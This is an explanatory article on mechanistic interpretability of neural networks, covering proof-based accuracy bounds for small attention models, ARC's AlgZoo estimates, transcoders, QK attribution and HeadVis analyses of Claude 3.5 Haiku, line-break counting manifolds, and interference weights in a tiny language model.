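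The head works by attending to the largest number and copying it. To prove that the answer is right, one first needs a minimum for the attention on the largest number, which comes from the query-key table. If that number's attention logit is at least $\delta$ above the other three, its weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+3e^{-\delta}}$$

If the largest number is 40 and none of the others is above 38, the average rise of 1.236 per step makes $\delta$ about 2.47, and 40 gets at least 80 per cent of the attention. A second table, of what the head copies, shows whether that is enough attention to give 40 the highest output logit. The same calculation covers every input with the same largest number, final number and minimum gap. The proof counts an input as wrong whenever the calculation can't guarantee the right answer.

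| Method | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 0.9992 | About 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 0.9531 | About 34 million |
| Group small numbers and assume the worst | 0.702 | About 2 million |
| The same, with a simplified query-key table | 0.675 | About 4 million |

The second method relies on a property of softmax that guarantees the model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler inputs made from the sequence's numbers. The last method replaces most of the query-key table with the single rising list described earlier, and allows for the largest possible effect of the part left out. This avoids multiplying out the full table, but saves no computation overall in these models.

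The models may be right on more inputs than the bound of 0.675 guarantees, because the proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful values. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. Optimal ablation instead uses the least harmful constant.

Much of the loss comes from treating related quantities separately. Suppose one part of a logit is $-y$ and another is $+y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the shared part of one term into the other before taking minimums. Without this step, the third method guarantees 0.349 instead of 0.702.

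They couldn't always avoid the problem. When they simplified each of the matrices that make up the query-key table, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the bound became useless. But among proofs of the same kind, the bounds reflected the quality of the explanation, tending to be higher for models whose table was closer to a single rising list. These models have no MLP, so the study doesn't show whether the method would work for plots of MLP inputs.

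### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, asks for an estimate instead of a proof. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. For ARC, explaining a model means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is deduced from the model's weights rather than from its results on sample inputs. ARC compares the error of this estimate with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation.

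The collection includes transformers, but ARC's worked examples are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons. Their task is to find the position of the second-largest number. The smallest example has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. The difference between its two logits has the form

$$a_0x_0-a_1x_1$$

with different positive coefficients in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the larger coefficient is always on the side that gives the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The model therefore makes mistakes only in a thin wedge next to the line $x_0=x_1$, and the angle of the wedge gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, and random sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to do as well.

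ARC also has a stricter test called surprise accounting, which adds up how unlikely each fact used in the explanation was beforehand. For example, finding that a weight is positive adds one bit, because it was equally likely to be negative. The explanation of the ten-parameter model totals about 40 bits, and the two near-equalities account for more than half of them. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that condition.

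The largest model that ARC says it more or less understands has 32 parameters. It reads three numbers, has four hidden neurons and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking every region separately would no longer count as a good explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. ARC used approximate symmetries between regions to reduce the work, and its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling.

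The next model that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers, and is 95.3 per cent accurate. Some of its neurons are easy to describe. One approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others compare the latest number with the largest of a set that leaves one out. ARC used this idea to build a model by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and reaches 99 per cent, but most of the trained model's neurons have no known counterpart in it. Eleven of the 16 remain largely unexplained, and ARC has no adequate estimate of the model's accuracy that doesn't rely on sampling. Sampling is hard to match, since 10,000 random sequences give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

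Readers of the post have since tried to explain the 432-parameter model. One approximated four of its neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the hidden state moves along a spiral, and that the output weights turn its angle into a position. Setting all but the two largest numbers to zero raised the accuracy to 100 per cent. This suggests that the other eight numbers cause the errors, although sequences with eight zeros are unlike the model's normal inputs. These accounts relied partly on observed activations, and none had yet produced the estimate that ARC asked for.

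### Do these standards ask too much?

A useful explanation may fail both tests. Gross and colleagues' account of attending and copying is short, and their ablations support it, yet the proofs that take the least compute guarantee much lower performance than the models achieve. This gap arises because small errors cancel in practice, but nobody can prove that they will. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation for this cancellation, and suggest considering a typical case instead of the worst case.

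ARC's standard avoids the worst case, but it may not measure human understanding. An algorithm could estimate a model's accuracy very well through steps nobody can follow. ARC partly concedes this, calling its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". Someone plotting MLP inputs may only want to know why a model confuses two answers, which they can learn without accounting for every neuron.

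ARC replies that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*. If researchers can't yet fully explain a model with a few hundred parameters, they can't yet fully explain one with billions. This is a strong argument against claims of *full* understanding, but it doesn't show that partial explanations are useless.

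Rare failures are a better reason to want the stricter standards. If a model fails on one input in 13,000, a test on 1,000 random inputs will show no failures about 93 per cent of the time. ARC's analysis of the ten-parameter model gives both the failure rate and where the failures occur. A sample of held-out inputs is enough to test the claim that a head usually attends to the larger number, but to show that it always does, we need to check every input or prove it from the weights.

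## Do these plots still work in larger language models?

A language model that reads ordinary text has too many possible inputs to run them all. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens, so a plot of its high and low inputs can only cover a sample. Choosing what to plot is also harder, because neurons in language models are often polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated things) and a single residual-stream vector carries many pieces of information at once.

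The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than its residual stream has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the text that the model represents as a direction. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,\,0),\qquad f_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}2\right),\qquad f_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}2\right)$$

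The model can estimate a feature's strength by taking a dot product with the feature's direction and applying ReLU. If only $f_2$ is active, with strength 1, the dot product for $f_1$ is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. But if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both active with strength 1, the result for each is only 0.5. The arrangement works as long as features are rarely active together, but no pair of axes shows all three features separately.

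### Learned features in place of neurons

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that supplied output directions for the bilinear TinyStories model, writes a vector as a sum of features:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i a_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i$ is its activation, which is never negative, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises activations, so only a few of the many thousands of features are active on any one token. Researchers label the features after training, usually from the texts that activate them most. This method can mislead, as it did with BERT's neurons.

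A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the MLP input $z$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}z+b_{enc}),\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(z)\approx W_{dec}\,a+b_{dec}$$

A transcoder is a wider MLP with fewer active neurons, so the earlier plots still work. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the direction in the MLP input that activates feature $i$. If $f_i$ is now column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, the feature directly adds $a_i\,(d\cdot f_i)$ to a logit difference, as a neuron does.

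*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* plots the inputs and outputs of this calculation for GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which should continue with a later year. For each feature, one curve shows how strongly each starting year activates it, and another shows how much it raises or lowers the logit of each possible answer. The three features that varied most in the eleventh MLP responded to certain ranges of years, raising the logits of the years that followed and lowering those of the years before. Keeping only the top features preserved more of the model's performance than keeping the same number of neurons, up to 23 features. Adding the 24th made performance drop sharply. The paper suggests this happened because that feature raised the logits of all the years by similar amounts, but an equal rise wouldn't change the order of the years,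 so this can't be the whole explanation.

The same paper also tested whether one can identify a feature without reading the texts that activate it. The researchers used only the weights and the active features to guess that one feature responds to semicolons between citations, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They then looked at the top examples, which confirmed the guess.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* had less tidy results on the same task. It used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features also write to later layers, and drew heatmaps of starting year against answer. The top examples for one feature suggested it picks out the larger of the years in a passage. But the heatmap showed that the feature favoured answers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it raised 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature was active for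 only one starting year, 11, though its top examples contained many other numbers. Goodfire doesn't know why the top examples and heatmaps disagree, but points out that the heatmaps treat each feature in isolation. It also chose the features from a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711.

### Splitting an attention logit into feature pairs

These analyses take the attention weights as given, so they can't explain why a head attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a method for this called QK attribution, which they developed at Anthropic. They first train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and use them to write out the query-side vector $x$ and the key-side vector $y$:

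$$x=\sum_i a_i f_i+b+r,\qquad y=\sum_j a'_j f_j+b+r'$$

The vectors $r$ and $r'$ are what the features fail to reconstruct. Because the attention logit is bilinear, it splits into one term for each pair of components:

$$s=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,a'_j\,\frac{f_i^{\top}W_{QK}f_j}{\sqrt d}+\text{terms containing } b,\ r \text{ or } r'$$

The fraction depends only on the weights and the features' directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls it a potential because it contributes to a real attention logit only when both features are active. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size, with their signs, and show the two features' descriptions side by side. With 50 active features, the bias and the unreconstructed part, each position has 52 parts, which gives 52 × 52, or 2,704, terms.

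Suppose a head has to choose between two quiz options, 1945 and 1776. At the query position, the feature "an answer is due" has an activation of 2 and "the question asks for a date" has an activation of 1. At 1945, "correct answer" has an activation of 3 and "option in a list" has an activation of 2.

| Query feature | Key feature | Potential | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer due (2) | Option in a list (2) | 1 | +4 |
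| Answer due (2) | Correct answer (3) | 0.5 | +3 |
| Date question (1) | Correct answer (3) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Date question (1) | Option in a list (2) | 0.25 | +0.5 |

If we leave out the other terms, the attention logit for 1945 is 6. If 1776 has only "option in a list", also at 2, its logit is 4.5, so 1945 gets about 4.5 times as much attention. The largest term in the table doesn't affect this ratio, because it is the same for both options. The difference in logits comes entirely from the two terms with "correct answer".

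### Yellow bananas and red ones

One of Kamath and colleagues' examples asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. Two groups of attention heads compared the two words directly. In what they call concordance heads, a "yellow" feature on the query side paired with a "banana" feature on the key side raised the attention logit, while "red" paired with "banana" lowered it. In discordance heads, the signs were reversed. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of that.

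They tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The eigenvalues of the QK matrix, which don't depend on the autoencoder's features, provide further support. These were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads, so similar vectors tend to produce higher attention scores in the first group and lower scores in the second.

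Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention logits but not how positions compete for attention. They have the terms for every position but no automatic way to pick out the negative ones that keep a head from attending elsewhere. Many language models also use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key transformations with position, so a single QK matrix doesn't cover every pair of positions.

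The part of the input that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct can matter just as much. In the quiz example, if the terms containing $r$ or $r'$ favoured 1776 by 2, the head would attend more to 1776 even though the named features favour 1945. On a real multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the option with active "correct answer" features. Kamath and colleagues wanted to know how the model had computed those features, but much of the input from other tokens came through "error nodes", which stand for what the autoencoders missed.

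### One head across many texts

QK attribution explains one pair of positions at a time. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying an attention head across a whole dataset. It starts with a scatter plot in which each dot is a head and the user chooses what the axes measure. Selecting a head shows texts coloured by attention weight, PCA plots of its queries, keys and outputs, and the QK terms for any pair of tokens.

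One of the measures finds induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, an induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copies it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the induction heads in early layers often matched exact tokens, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. In a poem, one of the looser heads attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. The top QK term paired a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head passed on only a line break, so the loose matching happened entirely in the QK matrix. A table of token pairs would have shown only a word fragment matched with a line break.

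Another head, in an early layer, did three unrelated things. It attended from one line break to the previous one, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from 776 to 1 in 1776 (the model splits such years into two tokens). All three PCA plots showed separate clusters for these behaviours. But neither the plots nor the QK terms showed that, among years, the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Luger and colleagues found this by varying the year in a fixed prompt, so it is still worth testing a small family of inputs in a large model.

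The tokens themselves don't always show why a head attends from one to another. In one text, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an ordinary "a". QK attribution found a feature for Zambia at "a", which an earlier head had written there from a Zambian name elsewhere in the text. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This fits their results on sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of them didn't. In 98 per cent of 185 such sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. They think this is only part of what the head does, since many of its real examples don't clearly fit.

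A single head may also be the wrong thing to plot. *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, compares learned features that can use several heads with features limited to one head each. The single-head version needed roughly two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. That suggests some behaviours are spread across heads, but Luger and colleagues say they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

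### How a model detects the end of a line

Feature pairs can also be a clue to something simpler. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line and compare that count with the length of earlier lines. In the first prompt they examined, the top QK term paired a query feature for "35 to 50 characters so far" with a key feature on the previous line break for "the last line had 40 to 60 characters".

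Several neighbouring count features were often active together, which suggested that they were pieces of a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual-stream vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. Line widths had a similar curve.

Certain heads, called boundary heads, rotate one curve to line up with the other. The previous-token head described earlier did the same with position vectors on a circle, but with an offset of one position rather than several characters. With a width of 50 and an offset of 5, the head attends most to the previous line break after 45 characters. If the counts lay on a straight line through the origin, the attention logit would be proportional to the count times the width, so it would keep rising with the count. The curve therefore lets the head detect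 a particular distance from the end of the line.

The evidence is a pair of heatmaps comparing the directions for every count with those for every width. According to the 2026 edition of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, the two sets of directions have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. After a boundary head applies its query and key weights, the similarity reaches nearly 1 slightly off the diagonal, where the count is a little below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

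A single boundary head gives similar output with 5 and with 17 characters left, so distinguishing these cases takes several heads with different offsets. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count directly by replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count, and this changed the model's prediction of a line break.

If the counts and the widths each had ten features, a list of QK terms would have 100 pairs to explain, whereas a rotation describes them all at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of breaking such a curve into pieces a "complexity tax". Avoiding it took them a lot of time, and they could do it because they knew which quantity to look for. Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same behaviour in four openly available models in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, and found that size alone doesn't determine how well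 a model predicts line breaks.

### Large weights that hardly matter

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows why reading a model's behaviour from the weights between its features, without looking at texts, can mislead even in a one-layer transformer. Turner and colleagues calculated virtual weights, which are the direct effects of one component on another through the residual stream. Examples include the potential of a feature pair in QK attribution and the amount an input token directly adds to an output token's logit.

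For the input token "IN", the largest virtual weight on the logits favours "utions", which would make "INutions". That string never occurs in the training data, so whenever the weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model has this weight because its residual stream is too narrow for it to set each virtual weight separately. A vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives about 16.8 million virtual weights from input to output tokens, but they all come from embedding and unembedding matrices with only 2.1 million entries in total. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for weights that are useless or harmful for this reason.

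Such a weight can survive training because other parts of the model usually outweigh it. Adding 3 to a token's logit raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.83, but raises a probability of one in a million only to about one in 50,000. Turner and colleagues therefore rank weights by effectiveness, meaning how much each weight changes the output probabilities on real text. The "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The top two in the new ranking are "T" and "E", both sensible continuations in capitals.

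In attention, too, a pair of features with a large potential has no effect if the two are never active in the same text, just as a pair of tokens has no effect if they never share a context.

But large weights are sometimes useful. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text were useful ones that led to parts of Chinese characters. Effectiveness is also an imperfect guide, since some fairly effective weights are harmful. Measuring the change in loss when a weight is removed shows whether that weight helps, but this takes far more computation.

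Removing the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.4. But the model has 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times its 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of them are helpful. They doubt that better filtering would reduce that number much, and suggest looking for a different set of components in which fewer weights matter.
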